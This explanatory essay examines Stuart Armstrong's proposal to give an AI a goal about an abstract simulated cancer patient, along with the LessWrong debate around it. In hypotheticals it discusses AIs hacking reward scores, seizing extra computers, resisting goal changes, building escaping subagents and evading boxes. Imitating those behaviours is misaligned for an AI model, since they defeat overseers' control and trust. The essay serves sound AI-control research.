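# "AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!": Stuart Armstrong's proposal to give an AI goals about a fictional case

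## The proposal: a simulated patient in a sealed room

In August 2015 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a short proposal titled *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* on LessWrong, a site where people discussed many early ideas about AI safety. Armstrong wanted to get useful work out of an AI far more capable than its makers without having to trust it. He suggested giving the AI a goal about a fictional case, a simulated cancer patient in a simulated room, with nothing outside the room for the goal to refer to. People would study how the AI cured this patient and then adapt the treatment for real patients.

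The proposal responds to the difficulty of writing down an AI's goals. Researchers often describe a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. If the number rises as fewer people have cancer, the AI can raise it by curing patients or by killing them, and killing may be easier for a powerful system. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, meaning that the result satisfies the goal as written but defeats its purpose. When a weak system has a slightly wrong goal, someone notices the bad result and fixes the goal. A powerful system could do its damage before anyone had the chance. It would also have a reason to resist the fix, because changing its goal would make the original goal less likely to be achieved.

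One old response is boxing, which means keeping an AI from affecting the world except through a few controlled channels. A very tight box might hold an Oracle, an AI whose only action is to answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines how to control and use one. But somebody has to read the answers. Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You’re a Simulation* describes a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about whether a person who talks with a boxed superintelligence by text for five hours could avoid being persuaded to open the box. If the AI has any preference about the world outside, it can use its answers to act on that world.

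Armstrong knew of these worries. In March 2015 he went on a two-day solitary retreat to think up control methods, and he opened *New(ish) AI control ideas*, his index of the results, with the common objections that defeat most proposals. They include that humans can be manipulated, that the design can fail once the AI builds other agents, and that a restriction encourages the AI to hack it instead of obeying it. His general answer was that designers should define the property they want and code it in, since it will not arise on its own. The fake patient is an attempt to define and code in indifference to the real world.

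### The room and the goal

Armstrong starts from an extremely detailed model of a sealed room. The room contains a human, some medical equipment, and enough food, drink, air, entertainment and energy for a month. The equipment might include programmable surgical tools, apparatus for mixing chemicals, and a loudspeaker for talking to the patient. The designers also specify input channels, which carry commands into the room, and output channels, which carry information out.

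The abstract room is easy to confuse with the running simulation. The abstract room is Armstrong's room taken as a mathematical object, in the way that a chess position is an object whether or not anyone has set up a board. The running simulation is the physical computation that people carry out to see what happens in the abstract room. Armstrong's AI has preferences only about the abstract room.

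Armstrong's post has no formulas, but the idea can be written in symbols. Let M be the model, let c be a series of commands, and let M(c) be the complete history of the room when it receives those commands. The utility function U assigns a number to every such history, with a high number if the patient ends up alive and without cancer. The AI looks for the c that maximizes U(M(c)). No term in that expression stands for the computer, its building, or the people who will read the output. Engineers try to cut an ordinary box off from the rest of the universe with hardware or with limits on the AI's motives. Armstrong calls his box the ultimate one because it has no "rest of the universe" outside it. The main dispute about the proposal is whether a real machine would treat its goal this way, and several of the post's first commenters doubted that it would.

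### Killing the patient, and trying again

The designers then give the patient an advanced cancer and define "alive and not having cancer" as well as they can. Armstrong does not need the definition to be rigorous. He expects the first version to fail, probably because the AI will kill the patient by exploiting a loophole nobody had noticed.

Suppose the designers defined "alive" as having a beating heart and "not having cancer" as having no malignant cells. A corpse with a pump attached would meet both definitions. On seeing this, the designers would add that the patient must be able to walk and hold a conversation, perhaps put more tools in the room, and run everything again from the same starting state. Next time the AI might keep the patient well only until the moment of the check, so the designers would extend the check over a longer period. The supplies last a month, so they would have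 to restock the room to extend it further. After a few rounds of this, Armstrong thinks, the AI would probably produce something that people would recognise as a cure.

People want to learn the AI's method from the exercise. As a secondary part of its goal, the AI outputs the results of its process, and anyone who has the commands and the model can also replay the history and stop it at any point. If the room is detailed enough, doctors could adapt the treatment. If it is not, Armstrong suggests giving the AI people with different types of cancer and comparing what it does for each, or requiring one solution that works for all of them. Under that last requirement, the AI can no longer fit a list of commands to one body, and it gains little from a trick that exploits an oddity of a single patient.

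Armstrong's proposal is attractive because it lets people recover from mistakes. Most safety proposals need people to get everything right in advance, which they are bad at. Armstrong's relies on understanding what went wrong afterwards and correcting it, which people do better. A real patient who dies can't be brought back, and a real superintelligence with a bad goal may not allow a second attempt, but people can reset the abstract room as often as they like. Commenters immediately raised the separate question of what the simulated patient is owed in the meantime.

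Still, "a few iterations" is a guess, and Armstrong gives no argument for the number. The loop catches only the failures that people notice. It would catch a dead patient, but it could miss one who can no longer form new memories unless somebody thinks to test for that. Armstrong also points out that every round of testing and changing selects for runs that people approve of, so the process optimises for human approval, which he does not consider a safe target. The first rounds seem well worth having because they rule out cures that kill the patient, but by the fiftieth the designers may mostly have selected for cures that look good to them. For a related reason, he rules out releasing an AI into the world because it behaved well in the room. The two settings differ too much for good behaviour in one to be much evidence of good behaviour in the other.

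One commenter on the post doubted that an AI confined to a fixed model could discover anything new. If the designers can already model the body and the scalpel that precisely, the commenter argued, they will get an excellent surgeon that never invents a tool, and an evolutionary algorithm might do nearly as well. Others replied that a well-defined environment leaves plenty of room for invention. They pointed out that people have made all their inventions from a handful of kinds of particle, and that the designers could put a machine shop in the room, or even a device that makes anything the AI can supply a blueprint for. The replies seem right to me as a matter of logic, because a new drug is a new arrangement of atoms that the model already covers.

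That holds only as far as the model's chemistry is right, of course.

### Christiano's abstract human and AIXI's boundary

Armstrong calls his proposal a reversal of an idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which an abstract human constrains the AI's motives or decisions. He does not say which of Christiano's proposals he means, but one that fits is a 2012 scheme. In it, the designers describe a person mathematically, imagine that person with practically unlimited time to reflect, and have the AI adopt whatever goal the person would settle on. The AI then pursues that goal in the real world. In Armstrong's proposal, people write a rough goal themselves, and the AI's actions take effect within the abstraction.

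The other comparison is with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a perfectly rational agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations, gives shorter programs a higher prior (the probability assigned before seeing any evidence), and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could do the full calculation. The model also places the agent outside its environment, connected to it only by an input line and an output line. Researchers call this a Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. No physical machine has such a boundary, because it is made of the same stuff as its surroundings and somebody can unplug it.

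Armstrong describes AIXI as operating on the real world while pretending to exist in an abstract one, whereas his AI exists in the real world and operates on an abstract one. The fiction is then true, in a sense, because the specified channels really are the only way to affect the abstract room. In *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds*, a 2016 reworking of the idea, he argues that sealed boxes and Cartesian boundaries are only partly true of physical systems, but that a model is exactly true within itself.

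### Safeguards

Rerunning the experiment creates another problem, because an AI that cared about the patient in the next run would have a stake in what the experimenters do between runs, and so in the real world. Armstrong therefore wants the AI to have no preferences about future versions of itself, and he suggests several ways to achieve this. The designers could reset the AI after each run, or discount the future so steeply that later runs count for almost nothing. They could use indifference, adjusting the utility function so that the AI gains nothing from an event turning out one way or another, or they could penalise the AI for having a large impact. He also mentions barriers to acausal trade, a kind of cooperation in which agents that cannot communicate each do their part because they predict that the other will. Without such a barrier, today's AI might help next week's because it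 expects similar treatment. He adds that careful programming of the problem might be enough. These suggestions are mostly references to other research rather than finished methods, and much of the proposal's safety depends on them. If they work, the AI has no motive to plant anything in its output that would trap or seduce a reader, which is the advantage over an ordinary Oracle.

Armstrong would make the simulated patient "obedient and dumb". An obedient patient takes the medicine when told to over the loudspeaker, so the AI never has to work out how to manipulate a human with techniques that might also work on the people studying the run. The AI also couldn't use a dumb patient as an assistant for complicated projects.

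Armstrong would also prefer that the AI not handle the room directly. It could instead create a subagent, a lesser program that acts on its behalf, with fixed limits on memory and processing speed. On a physical computer, the subagent might get around these limits by finding storage its designers overlooked. Armstrong therefore puts it in an extension of the abstract room, which need not follow the laws of physics and can simply be an abstract model of computation. The limits there are exact by definition. He thinks designers should move as much of the AI into the room as they can, perhaps eventually all of it.

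The remaining danger is that the AI builds a general intelligence inside the room, a second mind that could work on any problem. Armstrong rates the risk as low because such a mind should still be motivated to affect only the room. That is optimistic, since his own index lists instability under the creation of subagents among the stock objections, and within a month he had published another post titled *The subagent problem is really hard*.

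Armstrong's remedy is to ask the AI whether the room's history contains a general intelligence, according to some imperfect criteria, and to change things in the room until the answer is no. He insists on asking rather than writing a ban into the goal. A ban would reward the AI for finding a history that meets the criteria, which gives it a reason to search for minds that the criteria miss. If the criteria appear only in a question, the AI gains nothing by getting around them.

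The argument does show that the AI has no reason to lie, but the AI also needs a reason to tell the truth, and it gains nothing from a correct answer if its utility function concerns only the patient. The designers would need to reward accuracy separately. They would also need to fix the history before asking the question, so that the AI could not choose a history to suit its answer. The AI must also be indifferent to reruns, because answering "yes" leads to one.

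Changing the room until the answer is "no" is also a search, carried out by people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all successful runs contain a general intelligence and that the criteria miss one such mind in ten. Out of a hundred runs, the fifty without a general intelligence and five of the fifty with one get a "no", so a "no" is wrong about one time in eleven. If ninety of the hundred contain a general intelligence, ten runs without one and nine with one get a "no", which is then wrong almost half the time. Repeating the procedure does not make these odds worse as long as the changes are blind. But if designers study which changes turned a "yes" into a "no" and make more of the same kind, they do part of the work of hacking the criteria themselves. Asking whether the AI built a general intelligence is still better than forbidding it to, because a ban would push a powerful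 optimiser towards the minds the criteria miss. How much protection asking gives depends on how often a good cure involves building a mind, which nobody knows.

### An earlier version

The core of the idea predates Armstrong's post. In LessWrong's February 2010 open thread, during a conversation about AIs in virtual worlds, a commenter suggested putting the problem people want solved into the virtual world and defining the AI's utility function in terms of that world and that problem. Armstrong published a companion piece, *The virtual AI within its virtual world*, on the same day as the cancer post, 24 August 2015. In the discussion of that piece, a reader said they had posted something similar five years earlier, which fits the 2010 comment. The reader added that the application to a fake cancer was new to them and looked like a really good idea at first glance.

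The 2010 commenter ended by asking whether anyone saw holes in the plan. Someone replied that it is very hard to tell how such an AI would interpret its goal once it learned that a real world existed.

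## What the goal attaches to: the abstract room or the computer running it

The 2010 reply points out that the goal "the patient in the room is cured" can describe either a mathematical object or a physical machine. A powerful AI would do very different things under each reading.

On the mathematical reading, the AI maximises the room's value, which is U(M(c)) in the notation above. On the physical reading, it maximises the recorded score, the number that the simulation leaves in the computer's memory at the end of a run. The two numbers agree as long as the computer works properly and nobody interferes with it. Suppose the best commands the AI has found are worth 0.6, but it can also write a 1 into the memory. If it does, the recorded score becomes 1, but the commands are still worth 0.6 in the abstract room, just as altering a blackboard doesn't change the product of seven and eight. An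 AI that maximises the room's value therefore gains nothing by tampering, while one that maximises the recorded score has a reason to take over the machine and keep people away from it, since they might change the number back.

A goal can be small without being abstract. *The Friendly AI Game* (2011), a LessWrong thread in which people proposed goals for an AI and others explained how each would go wrong, opens with the idea of an AI whose goals concern only some small geographical area. Someone had already pointed out that such an AI would probably convert the rest of the universe into a factory for improving its area. Events elsewhere can affect a patch of land or a computer, but not a mathematical object.

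### An AI with nothing outside its world

In the same thread, a commenter called cousin_it proposed starting an AI in a sandbox universe such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The AI would have a prior that this universe is the only one. Its utility function would reward it for writing, at a chosen spot on the grid, the answer to a formally specified question. People would run the grid for many cycles, stop it and read the answer.

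Whether the AI can come to believe in a computer outside the room depends on its prior. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. cousin_it did not know how to encode the belief that the universe the AI observes is all that exists. The proposed prior instead encodes the belief that "this mathematical structure is all that exists", which programmers can write down. A reader of Armstrong's companion post of 24 August 2015 thought the idea should work if the prior specifies a single mathematical world, but not if it spreads over many worlds weighted by simplicity. A spread-out prior like AIXI's gives some weight to a world in which physical people run the room on a physical computer, and evidence can then increase that weight.

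*Imagine a world where minds run on physics* describes an agent that sits wholly inside such a structure. A Game of Life grid can contain a pattern that works as a computer. That computer can hold a description of the whole grid, including itself, and can build things using "guns" that fire streams of cells at each other. The agent, its tools and everything it cares about are then all parts of the grid.

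Another participant objected that a system with no knowledge of an external world is just a theorem prover. It could not translate a book well, they said, because its universe would contain no information about what readers like. cousin_it answered that an AI in a simulated universe can be as intelligent as one in the real world, and can improve itself. The objection is weaker for the cancer room, because the designers supply the relevant facts about bodies and drugs in M.

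One commenter on *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* accepted the comparison with mathematics. Most AIs take in data, infer a model of the world and act on it. This one would be given its model and would search for a series of actions that reaches a goal within it, as a program does when it factors a large number or finds the shortest path through a maze. On this view, the room is "just a really really big formal math problem". The commenter conceded that building a powerful AI that never tries to infer its own world model is a separate problem.

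In 2018 Alex Mennen, another LessWrong contributor, imagined a small abstract world that has physics much like ours and contains the AI itself. The AI runs on idealised hardware and rearranges the rest of that world. People simulate the world so they can watch and copy what the AI does, but neither they nor their computers exist in it. Trying to manipulate them would achieve nothing in the abstract world and would waste effort there, so the AI would reject the idea if it ever came up. An accurate simulation of the AI would do the same.

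This is a good argument about an AI that fits the description. The objections mostly concern whether a real machine would fit it.

### How the real world gets back in

One objection in the 2010 discussion was that physical control makes a virtual goal easier to reach. An AI that wants virtual paperclips could turn the universe into a computer and copy paperclips straight into memory, which takes fewer resources than running a virtual factory. Copying raises only the recorded score, so an AI with a goal about the abstract world would have no reason to do it. But designers could easily build the wrong goal by accident, since any program that checks whether it has reached a goal does so by reading some piece of memory. A participant suggested writing the AI to treat a hole in its virtual machine as an error to work around rather than exploit. Someone else, replying to a different boxing idea,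 said that designers would still have to prove that the AI's goals stay stable. The same requirement applies here.

In 2015 a commenter objected that the patients get their cancer from the real world, so to cure them for good, the AI would have to take over the real world and stop people from making more sick patients. The reply was to define the motivation entirely in terms of the model and to reset the AI between episodes. Unsatisfied, the commenter described an AI whose only goal is to win an online shooting game. It might look up its opponents' real names and upset them over the chat, or send armed police to their homes. The comparison fails in one respect, because real players supply some of the moves in that game, so upsetting them changes how it goes. In the abstract room, the patient's illness is part of M and the only input is c. Stopping people from creating patients would give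 them a different model to run, but the patient in this one would be exactly as ill as before.

A subtler worry in the 2011 thread was that an AI certain that its sandbox is the only universe might break out without knowing it. It might take the outside for a strange property of its own world, as people exploit quantum mechanics without thinking that they have left the universe. cousin_it replied that the AI's prior fixes the rules and the complete initial state, so it gives strange properties zero probability. Another participant then asked what would happen when a cosmic ray flipped a bit in the real computer. The AI would see its laws of physics broken, and it might also wonder why anyone would have given it these particular goals. cousin_it answered that no evidence can change a probability of zero. That is correct, but it doesn't settle what the AI does next. If an observation is impossible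 under the AI's only hypothesis, Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero, and the AI's behaviour then depends on details of the code that the argument leaves out. A practical suggestion from the thread was to compute every cell several times and halt if the results disagree.

The sandboxed AI might also build agents that lack its prior. Such an agent could work out that an outside world exists and use that knowledge to overthrow the AI. Mennen's picture does not remove this risk, because an agent in the abstract world could bet that somebody is watching and try to send them a message, which the running simulation would reproduce. The best reply is that a rebellious subagent would make the AI lose its score in the room, so a competent AI has its own reason not to build one, though the strength of this reply depends on how well the AI can control what it builds.

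A commenter in 2015 extended the doubt to the AI's thinking in general. Any AI that learns will form its own models of the room, and the designers would have to prove that none of those models ever represents more than the room. The commenter thought this would be at least as hard as ordinary boxing. A program that searches through possible commands avoids this problem, but it does not improve itself.

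The objection that seems hardest to answer came from one of Mennen's readers in 2018, who asked why the AI would not want more computing power. Suppose it can find commands worth 0.6 on its present computer and 0.9 with a hundred times the power. The extra power does not change the room itself, but the better commands raise the room's value from 0.6 to 0.9. If an attempt to seize more computers succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves the AI switched off with a value of 0, the attempt is worth 0.9q, which is more than 0.6 whenever q is above two thirds. Yudkowsky gave a similar example in the 2011 thread, in which an AI built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem of pure mathematics, converts the solar system into computing material and kills the people who asked.

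A goal about an abstract object is therefore not enough. The AI in the example has the right goal but is still dangerous, because it knows about real computers and can act on them. Mennen's AI has no incentive to seize more computers, because its hardware is part of the abstract world and no others exist there. If it spent time influencing spectators, it might end up with commands worth 0.55 instead of 0.6. The critic thought designers would need an AI that wants to compute what it would do without any modification or extra power, and found it very hard to imagine how to build one. After Mennen's explanation, the critic said the picture was clearer but was not sure whether any of their beliefs had changed.

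Theories of ideal agents offer little help with this problem because they mostly assume conditions in which it doesn't arise. An agent with unlimited computing power would have no reason to seek more. *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) criticizes the work leading up to and including AIXI for ignoring real-world constraints, most importantly limited computing resources.

Armstrong also gives the AI a secondary goal of outputting the results of its process, and that output is an event in the real world. If the AI gets even 0.01 utility for delivering a report, it has a small reason to keep the computer on and the file intact. Once it has done all it can for the patient, it can only gain more utility by making delivery more likely. The designers can avoid this problem by giving delivery no value. The program then computes an answer and stops, and people read the result,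 much as they read it off the grid in cousin_it's version.

### Armstrong's repairs

The safeguards that Armstrong listed in the cancer post address different parts of the problem. Resetting erases the AI's memory between runs, so it can't carry a plan from one run to the next, but this doesn't stop it from seizing more computers during a run. Discounting makes slow plans unattractive. If value shrinks by one percent an hour, commands worth 0.9 that arrive after ten days count for about 0.08, well below 0.6 now. But if the extra computers take only an hour to get, the same commands count for 0.89, which is still more than 0.6.

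Indifference would cancel the gain directly. In the example, the designers could give the AI an extra 0.3 whenever the new computers fail to arrive, so that it ends up with 0.9 either way. But they have to name the event in advance, and a powerful AI may find a source of computing power they didn't anticipate.

Reduced impact is meant to cover events that nobody thought of. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) write the AI's utility as U = u − μR, where u is the task, R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ sets how heavily that change counts. R compares the world with one in which the AI never turned on. To make that a real possibility, the designers might send the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. One version of R uses millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and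 the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. It measures the largest difference that turning the AI on makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. An AI that took over the world's computers would have difficulty keeping all of them unchanged.

The penalty R fits the cancer room awkwardly because it is about the real world, so adding it gives the AI the kind of preference that the abstract room was supposed to remove. A cure for cancer would also change the world a great deal once people read it, and an AI penalised for impact might prefer to output something useless. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss loopholes that allow a chosen impact, but the designers would need one here from the start. Reduced impact looks more useful as a backup, in case the AI's goal turns out to involve the real world after all.

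In the discussion of his companion post, Armstrong wanted a design that stays safe even if the AI knows that pressing a button will bring it extra resources. This is a stricter test than staying safe because the AI is ignorant of the outside. The AI should leave the button alone because the button is not part of its description. Two weeks later, on 9 September, Armstrong (2015) tried to write such a program in *How the virtual AI controls itself*.

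The program, Q, receives a virtual world V, which accepts a single string of commands O, and a threshold T for the utility function u. It also receives P, the complete specification of an algorithm, including its virtual machine and memory. Q looks for a string O that P would return when given V, and for which the expected value of u given O is above T. If Q finds such a string, it returns it; otherwise it returns nothing. Armstrong then replaces P with Q, so that Q searches for a string that Q itself would return on its own machine.

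Offering to make the patient's cancer milder would not influence this program, because it calculates expected value over the unmodified world. Offering it more memory creates a problem because of how P is defined. The program can start by assuming that if it proves a string good enough, then Q returns that string. On a bigger machine, it is no longer Q and can't assume this. Armstrong tentatively concludes that the program would reject small offers of resources and be indifferent to large ones. This may be because a slightly bigger machine loses the assumption and gains little, while a vastly bigger one could simulate Q in full and return whatever Q would have returned.

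The threshold T also helps. With T at 0.5, commands worth 0.6 are good enough, so the program has no reason to pursue the 0.9. With T at 0.8, the program returns nothing, and people can see that it failed. But Armstrong acknowledges that the superintelligence is hidden in the word "find" and in the calculation of expected value. A real mind would have to do both through some process running on a physical machine.

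His 2016 reworking instead rewards the AI for switching itself off when it notices the outside world. A participant in the 2011 thread had suggested an earlier, cruder version of this idea. The sandbox would contain a device that gives the AI the largest utility its number format allows and then halts everything. Instructions for finding the device would be left outside, so that an escaped AI would go back in and stop. Others answered that the AI would spend all its time looking for the device. It might also send a subroutine back to collect the reward while the AI itself carried on outside.

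In Armstrong's version the AI holds two hypotheses. H1 is that its model of the virtual world is entirely correct, and H2 is that random bits in that world sometimes flip. It also has a button B that ends the virtual world, the AI included. It maximises

u* = r^T((u|H1) + (2|H2)),

where u lies between 0 and 1, T is now the time step at which the AI presses B, and r is a discount factor slightly below 1. While the AI trusts its model, it works on u and presses B when it has done what it can. From the inside, any interference from the real world looks like bits that flip for no reason, and so does an unexplained increase in the AI's own abilities. Both raise the probability of H2, under which pressing B is worth 2, more than any cure. Extra computing power, the bait in the 2018 objection, becomes a reason to stop.

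How soon the AI stops depends on r. Armstrong gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose u is 0, fifty more steps of work would raise it to 0.9, and p is the probability of H2. If the formula is read as an average over the two hypotheses, pressing B at once is worth 2p, and pressing it after fifty more steps of work is worth r^50 × (0.9(1 − p) + 2p). With r = 0.99, the AI shuts down at once only if p exceeds about 0.41. With r = 0.999, p must exceed about 0.90, so an AI patient enough for a long treatment would keep working despite strong signs that someone was interfering with it.

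The designers could raise the reward under H2. Changing it from 2 to 200 lowers the 0.90 threshold to about 0.08, but the AI would then abandon useful work on a fairly weak suspicion. A large reward also makes it more important that the AI cannot bring about H2, for instance by provoking people to interfere. Armstrong expected that the formula could be improved and that it might involve unfortunate trade-offs.

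Armstrong also described a variant he had given up, in which the AI would know about the real world but set that knowledge aside. It would look for the best action that a particular machine, A, could compute, knowing that it was machine A. It would not try to modify itself, because it would then no longer be A. Armstrong saw that such an AI would also try to stop people from modifying it. That is a preference about the real world, and the AI might set up an isolated part of itself to act on that preference. The September 2015 program may have the same weakness, because it also depends on the AI remaining one particular machine.

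### What training puts in

All of these designs assume that the AI has whatever goal its designers wrote down, but developers of current models can't assume that. In reinforcement learning, they have a model attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. A physical computation produces the score, so training can respond to the room's value only through the recorded score. A model that cured the patient in every training run might have acquired a goal about the abstract room or a goal about the score, and the training runs would look the same either way.

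Reward hacking is a well-known result of reinforcement learning, in which a trained system learns to raise its score without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. Suppose the program that scores the room has a bug and gives full marks whenever the patient's record is blank. A model that found this bug during training would score well by blanking the record, and training would make it do so more often. Exploiting a bug is much less extreme than seizing the computer that stores the score, but training would still have moved the model towards raising its score and away from curing the patient.

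Armstrong advises varying the patients, but training the AI this way might strengthen two habits. A sound treatment may work across many patients, but so does exploiting a flaw in the program that checks them all. The concern is smaller if designers write the goal into a planner's search and use varied patients only to test it.

Developers also have no obvious way to install cousin_it's prior through training. They can tell a model that its world is a simulation, but this doesn't make the model give the real world a probability of zero, because it can weigh the statement against other evidence. The belief also gives no protection if the model's commands do reach real machines, and a model that holds it firmly has one less reason to be careful.

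## Whether the cure would work on real people, and what is owed to the simulated one

An AI whose goals concern only the abstract room has no reason to make its cure work anywhere else. The value of the exercise depends on transfer, the degree to which a solution found in a model also works in the real world. Armstrong's case for transfer rests mostly on how detailed the model is. If it represents the patient's body accurately, a treatment that cures this patient should cure a real one with the same disease, for the same physical reasons. Varying the patients and having people study the method before anyone uses it help weed out cures that depend on a peculiarity of one body or of the room.

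### How good the model would have to be

Armstrong admits in *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* that this assumes a nearly perfect model. He thinks it would require at least whole-brain emulation, a simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would.

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* states that scientists have not recorded the full brain of any organism at the level of single neurons. *The state of brain emulation report 2025 launched*, a post announcing the report, describes models of a tiny worm that reproduce some of its behaviour, and models of the fruit fly that reproduce known circuit activity. According to the report, faithful emulation is plausible within the decade for animals with fewer than a million neurons, but a human has about 86 billion. Researchers have run simulations approaching that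 size, but with simplified biology. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away.

AI might shorten that wait, though the report identifies experimental data as the main bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects that by 2030 mapping a brain's connections will cost about a dollar per neuron, or roughly $86 billion for a whole human brain.

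An emulated brain is also only part of a patient. To find a drug, the AI would need a simulated liver that breaks the drug down, an immune system that reacts to it, and a tumour that can become resistant, all of which Armstrong's "at the very least" has to include.

Armstrong makes two suggestions for working with an inferior model. The AI could produce a limited subagent, which people would run in a real environment roughly equivalent to the room and stop if anything looked dangerous. Or the AI could return a broad category of strategies that contains the ideal one, and people would search within it. He doesn't develop either suggestion, and he says the general problem is unsolved.

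A commenter on the post proposed a simulation that follows known scientific laws and pauses whenever events go too far beyond what is well understood. People would then run a real experiment, feed the result back in and resume the simulation. This is an appealing way to do science, but the program has to detect when it should pause, and it can't do that for a reaction its designers never knew about, as it could for one they had marked as poorly understood.

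Armstrong notes that designers can already specify the whole model for problems close to mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* describes how dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. Such a proof transfers completely, because the theorem and its formal version are both about whole numbers. The remaining risk is that somebody writes the formal statement slightly wrong and the AI proves the wrong thing. People can guard against that by reading the statement, which is far shorter than the proof.

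### Rough models and many candidates

Most useful problems are harder to model accurately than a theorem but easier than a cancer patient. In his 2016 reworking of the idea, Armstrong proposed using rough models anyway and learning from their failures, which he called "testing models to destruction". Sometimes the AI will propose something that breaks the model, and people will have to work out whether it reveals a flaw or an insight. His example is setting interest rates to −1 percent. An economist might change the model to forbid this, or might notice that a government could get the same effect by other means.

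He also described a drug search in which people give the AI a library of possible drugs and the details of a site on a protein, and ask which drugs would bind there. The drugs it picked would bind in the model but might not bind in reality. People could test the top 1,000 in a laboratory, and Armstrong expected that at least one would probably bind. If none did, they would learn that their model of molecules was very bad, because a method that succeeded even 0.3 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance of producing no hits in 1,000 independent tries.

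Current AI systems do much better than one in a thousand on a similar task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports laboratory evidence that small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs bound to all five targets. GPT-6.2 wrote programs to design the proteins' shapes, while specialised biology models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to make. A partner laboratory made 322 of the proteins and detected binding in 35, or 10.9 percent (羅 2026, *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*).

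At that rate, about 110 of 1,000 candidates would bind. Testing 26 would give a 95 percent chance of at least one hit, if the designs succeed or fail independently. But results varied widely between targets. Eighteen of the 35 hits were for a protein called IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA. If each target received an equal share of the designs, people would have to test about 190 candidates for TrkA to get the same 95 percent chance.

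Other projects have done better than 11 percent. Vonk's *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs, or 27 percent, bound in a campaign that Anthropic's Claude ran with specialised design tools. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) gives hit rates of 36 to 88 percent for small binding proteins from another set of specialised models. The projects used different targets, so the percentages can't be used to rank the systems, but they show that a model can be far from perfect and still be worth searching.

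Binding to a target does not show that a protein would cure a disease. Researchers have yet to establish whether the GPT-6.2 proteins bind only to their targets, remain stable, have the intended biological effect, or are safe to give to anyone. A method that fails 89 times in 100 can be a good one because the laboratory test is quick and harmless, but nobody would accept that failure rate from treatments tried directly on patients.

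### When the harm comes later

In Armstrong's flu example, the model has one level for cells and another for the spread of infections between people, with a rule that connects them. The AI, whose goal is to cure the flu, designs a virus that infects people and rewrites their DNA to make them almost immune. People test the virus, find that it works and release it. A few years later the virus kills everyone, which also satisfies the AI's goal.

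Suppose, with invented numbers, that the immunity alone would leave 5 percent of people catching flu each year. Killing everyone would prevent those cases too, so an AI that minimises flu cases over fifty years would get a better score from the lethal virus than from a harmless one. A two-year trial would detect only the immunity. Scientists who asked how the virus worked would find a good answer in the rewritten DNA and might stop looking. Armstrong concludes that people must make sure the mechanism they find is the only one by which the solution works. He adds that designers could define death in the model and check whether the AI is using it to reach the goal, which would catch this virus but not one that left everybody blind.

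The AI in this example has no goals about real people. Its virus kills them because the model describes human cells accurately. With a cruder model, the AI might have produced a virus that did nothing.

In 2018 one of Mennen's readers argued that human designers use a great deal of common sense, so their solutions meet many constraints that they could not easily put into words. Occasionally a constraint turns out to be unnecessary, and people call dropping it thinking outside the box. But most of the constraints are useful because they rule out a vast number of bad designs before anyone considers them, and a virtual world does not contain them by default. The reader also found it hard to imagine a virtual world similar enough to ours for solutions to transfer, even with some adjustment afterwards.

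Mennen agreed that this could be difficult and would probably limit what people could do, but he saw no reason why it would stop them from getting anything useful. He replied that many engineering tasks need no more explicit knowledge of physics than people already have. That seems right about physics, and the protein results support it, but it doesn't address the unspoken constraints. An engineer who knows all the physics of a bridge can still forget to tell the AI that ships must pass underneath.

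### Simulated diabetes patients

Medicine already uses simulated patients to test treatments for type 1 diabetes. People with this disease produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. An artificial pancreas measures their blood sugar and doses insulin automatically, and a bad dosing program can kill them. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for animal trials of such systems in 2008. Its 300 virtual patients are split equally among adults, adolescents and children. The agency has since accepted it for preclinical tests of some insulin variants and glucose sensors, according to *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*.

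The simulator replaces animal testing, and trials on people follow. A 2012 review, *Diabetes Technology*, explains that the simulator can run a day of treatment in under two seconds, which lets researchers try extreme situations and reject poor designs early. The review also stresses that good performance in the simulator does not guarantee the same in a living body.

One reason is that the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator left out daily changes that occur in real patients. Many people's blood sugar rises in the early morning, an effect called the dawn phenomenon, and their response to insulin varies with the time of day. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* describes how, in those versions, the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner. A later version corrected this. An AI that optimised doses in the early versions could have given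 the same dose for a meal at any hour, scored very well, and left real patients with too little insulin at breakfast. Testing it on more virtual patients would not have revealed the mistake, because all 300 shared it. Armstrong's varied cancer patients would also share any error in their model.

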